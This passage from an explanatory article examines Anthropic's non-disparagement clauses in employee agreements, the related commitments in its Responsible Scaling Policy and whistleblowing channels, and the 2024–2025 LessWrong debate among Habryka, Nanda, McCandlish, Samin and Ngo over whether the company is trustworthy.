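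In one of them, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms on current, former or prospective staff if the terms "could impede or discourage" them from raising safety concerns in public. In the other, it promises that any non-disparagement clause in an agreement it offers won't stop the signer from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

Nanda's 2022 contract would have broken both promises. It required secrecy, and its exceptions probably didn't cover public criticism about safety, which the new commitment specifically protects. "Discourage" is also a stricter test than "forbid". Anthropic would arguably break its promise by using a clause that technically permits safety criticism but is so vague that a cautious person keeps quiet.

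The promise about disclosure rules out concealed non-disparagement agreements, though Anthropic can still keep the payment and the other terms confidential.

### What the commitment leaves open

McCandlish said in July that Anthropic was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements, but the company can still ask for them in individual negotiations. Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed McCandlish's assurances and added that if he ran Anthropic, he "just wouldn't use non-disparagement".

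The policy doesn't protect criticism that isn't about safety, and Anthropic doesn't define "safety concern," even in the policy's glossary. The term could cover only worries about what Anthropic's models might do, or it could also include anything that affects whether the company can be trusted to handle them, such as its lobbying or its treatment of earlier promises. A former employee who wanted to write about those topics would have to guess which reading the company would take.

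Mowshowitz had worried in July about who would decide. A footnote in the 2024 policy partly settles this. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic will follow the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These are two of the people a critic is most likely to be criticising. Anthropic will also try to clear up the ambiguity in the next update.

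The commitment also doesn't cancel older agreements. Someone who signed in 2022 still had to rely on McCandlish's comments or ask for an individual release, as Nanda did. "Imposing" a clause doesn't naturally include enforcing an old one against a former employee, though one could argue that it does.

### How durable it is

Anthropic has revised the policy seven times since then. The biggest rewrite came in February 2026, when the company stopped promising to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The rewrite kept the two sentences on employee agreements, and they appear word for word in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and is apparently still the latest. This is mildly reassuring, but letting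 former staff talk about safety is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing a model, so the promise hasn't been tested much.

Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. The board can change it on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog, so in theory it could not drop the commitment on employee agreements unnoticed.

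In his November 2025 post attacking Anthropic's leaders, Mikhail Samin gave a reason to doubt this. In 2023 the company had committed to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training. According to Samin, Anthropic removed that commitment from later versions of the policy without announcing it or noting it in the changelog. The October 2024 version has only a milder promise, to prepare "internal stakeholders" for possible pauses, and its changelog doesn't mention the difference.

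However, the changelog doesn't mention the new commitment on employee agreements either. The closest thing in the October 2024 entry, which Anthropic reprints in the current version, is a reference to new procedures for internal governance. A company has no obvious reason to hide a promise that makes it look good, so some of the omissions are probably due to rough summarising. Anyone who wants to know whether the commitment is still there has to read the policy itself.

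### Reporting a breach from inside

In the same list of measures, Anthropic promised to keep an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, to protect its users from retaliation, and to provide a way to take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. An employee had described an early form of this channel on LessWrong in July 2024, when the rules were a two-page internal document.

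Anthropic has since published them. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, explains that anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside platform, which research partners and organisations that evaluate the models can apparently use too. AIWI also stresses that what Anthropic published covers suspected breaches of the RSP and isn't a complete whistleblowing policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public.

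The narrow scope matters less for non-disparagement than for most subjects. The promise on employee agreements is part of the RSP, so staff could report a contract that violated it as a breach of the policy. For example, if someone in human resources reused an old template, a colleague who noticed could report it.

By 2026, Anthropic had tightened its reporting procedure. Staff can choose between recipients, at least one of whom must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets a quarterly update on all reports. But the RSP has no special route for complaints about the chief executive. A reader had asked for one in 2024, when the alternative contact was the chief executive's sister.

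An internal report also can't replace the ability to speak in public. Even when Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it promises only that it will tell the board, and says it "may" tell everyone else.

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to have external reviewers examine its reports on the risks of its models. The reviewers will have to protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company behaved during the review. These terms are closer to what Habryka wanted than the terms for employees are, because they protect ordinary secrets without placing a general limit on criticism.

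### What Habryka's post changed

Samin wrote that Anthropic corrected its practice only when it became publicly known. This conflicts with the company's account, which says it began reviewing its standard agreements on 1 June 2024, about a month before Habryka posted. Samin quotes McCandlish's sentence about the review but replaces the date with the word "recently", so his readers can't see the conflict. He gives no evidence that the date is wrong, although Anthropic is the only source for it.

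If it is right, the news about OpenAI two weeks earlier more likely prompted the review. That would still support a weaker version of Samin's charge, that Anthropic looked at its own contracts only after another company's had caused a scandal. The startup founder who defended Anthropic on LessWrong thought this was forgivable because hardly anyone had been paying attention to such clauses before then and legal changes take time.

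The post had a clearer effect on people who had already signed, because McCandlish gave them his assurances in his replies to Habryka. Anthropic may have been planning to contact them anyway, but McCandlish didn't mention a plan to do so. Nanda's release is the best-documented case, since he wrote that he asked for it after the comment thread started, but Anthropic did not contact him first.

It is less clear whether Habryka influenced the RSP. The October commitment covers the same two subjects that McCandlish had addressed in July, safety concerns and the freedom to disclose a non-disparagement clause, so Anthropic probably had the dispute in mind. But the scandal at OpenAI had raised both subjects too. Anthropic explained the new version only in general terms, as a response to what it had learned during the policy's first year, and gave no reason for adding the item. Habryka's post probably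 helped, but nobody has shown that Anthropic would have left out the commitment without it.

### What Habryka has said about trusting Anthropic

Habryka's comments in the 2024 thread show what he objected to, but he is not known to have said how much the episode changed his trust in Anthropic.

Habryka called the practice "quite sad" and a bad thing for a leading AI company to do when it claimed to put safety first. He thought secrecy had caused much of the harm from OpenAI's agreements, and that similar secrecy at Anthropic made the two cases more alike. He criticized the company's reply most sharply and suspected that part of it was a lie, though he also thanked McCandlish for answering.

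What Habryka wrote in 2024 doesn't show what he thought of Anthropic beforehand. In the 2023 argument about Wave, he had described going from recommending that company to feeling betrayed, but he described no such change with Anthropic. The agreements may have lowered a good opinion of Anthropic, confirmed a bad one, or made little difference.

The timing also makes any change in his trust harder to measure. Habryka had seen agreements before he posted, so any effect they had on him came before the public dispute, at a date he hasn't given. In July, readers could see only his reaction to Anthropic's answers.

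LessWrong's users criticised Anthropic on many other grounds, so criticism that Habryka or his colleagues made on those grounds can't fill this gap. One of the most discussed issues was whether the company had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that it had after talking to Dario Amodei. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong with Habryka, once raised this with several Anthropic employees, who told him it had never been an explicit commitment. He later regretted letting the matter drop, and wrote that people should be more sceptical of Amodei's other reassurances, even if the misunderstanding was an accident. Arnold was giving his own view rather than Habryka's, and his reason for distrust was unrelated to severance contracts.

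### A dispute over the word "untrustworthy"

Samin's post appeared on 28 November 2025 and opened with "Anthropic is untrustworthy." The secret agreements were one of its many criticisms. He also argued that the company's leaders had misled investors and staff about pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, had set up weak oversight of themselves, had lobbied to weaken AI safety laws in California and New York, and had quietly weakened the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. He asked employees to judge what the evidence showed as a whole, and to consider leaving their work on AI capabilities or pressing for stronger governance.

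He used the episode to argue that Anthropic's leaders fix problems when outsiders raise them and seldom before, and that they were deceptive even while fixing this one. The first claim depends partly on the disputed date of 1 June. For the second, he relied on Habryka's accusation and on Nanda's confirmation that his own contract had been explicit.

Samin left out evidence that helps Anthropic. He didn't include Nanda's caveats that McCandlish might not have known about the contract and that Nanda didn't think Anthropic had acted that badly. Samin's section on the agreements also omits McCandlish's second comment, which told people they could speak even if a non-disclosure clause had forbidden it, and the RSP commitment, made publicly more than a year earlier, to stop using concealed non-disparagement agreements.

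Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was one of the first to object. He agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that someone should collect the evidence in one place, but he criticised the verdict. He argued that a critic should name a standard of behaviour and compare the company with it, and that Samin had not explained whether Anthropic was untrustworthy compared with other AI companies, companies in general, or people in general. He also thought Samin had given too little attention to the possibility that leaders sometimes just change their minds. He advised readers to treat the post as a collection of links and mostly ignore its narrative.

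Ngo, who told readers to be careful with Habryka's claim against Anthropic, disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. He also disclosed that he was a friend of Habryka's and had recently donated to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that Habryka runs and that operates LessWrong. These ties mattered because Ngo's low opinion of Samin's criticism rested partly on an earlier post in which Samin, the writer who made most use of Habryka's claim, had attacked Habryka himself.

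Samin replied that a simple conclusion can still be true, and that "untrustworthy" can fairly describe a company as a whole even though it has many parts. He asked Ngo to identify unfair passages and promised to correct any that were wrong. Ngo's main example was the claim that Anthropic was as focused on making money as OpenAI. He couldn't tell whether Samin knew how the two companies divided their staff, computing power and executives' time, or had only noticed that both sell products. Samin also applied Ngo's criticism to Ngo himself, almost word for word, to show that it didn't meet its own standard. Ngo answered that he held prominent posts with strong headlines to a higher standard than comments, and that his own headline had been "I feel confused".

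Ngo is right that the word needs a standard, and the non-disparagement episode shows why. Another commenter suggested asking whether a company can be relied on not to break a promise without explaining to the people it was made to why it no longer applies. The agreements are weak evidence against Anthropic by that test, because it isn't known to have promised before 2024 that it wouldn't use them. They are much stronger evidence if the standard is whether a company answers directly when asked about its conduct, because McCandlish called explicit secrecy terms "unclear" and never gave Habryka the plain confirmation he asked for.

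An Anthropic employee who works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, also replied to Samin. He wrote that he had a lot of non-public information that pointed to the opposite conclusion, and that he kept a written list of things that would make him resign in protest. He also said that some of the accusations came from people he knew had lied about the company before. A reader objected that, without sharing the information, he was in effect asking everyone to defer to his judgment.
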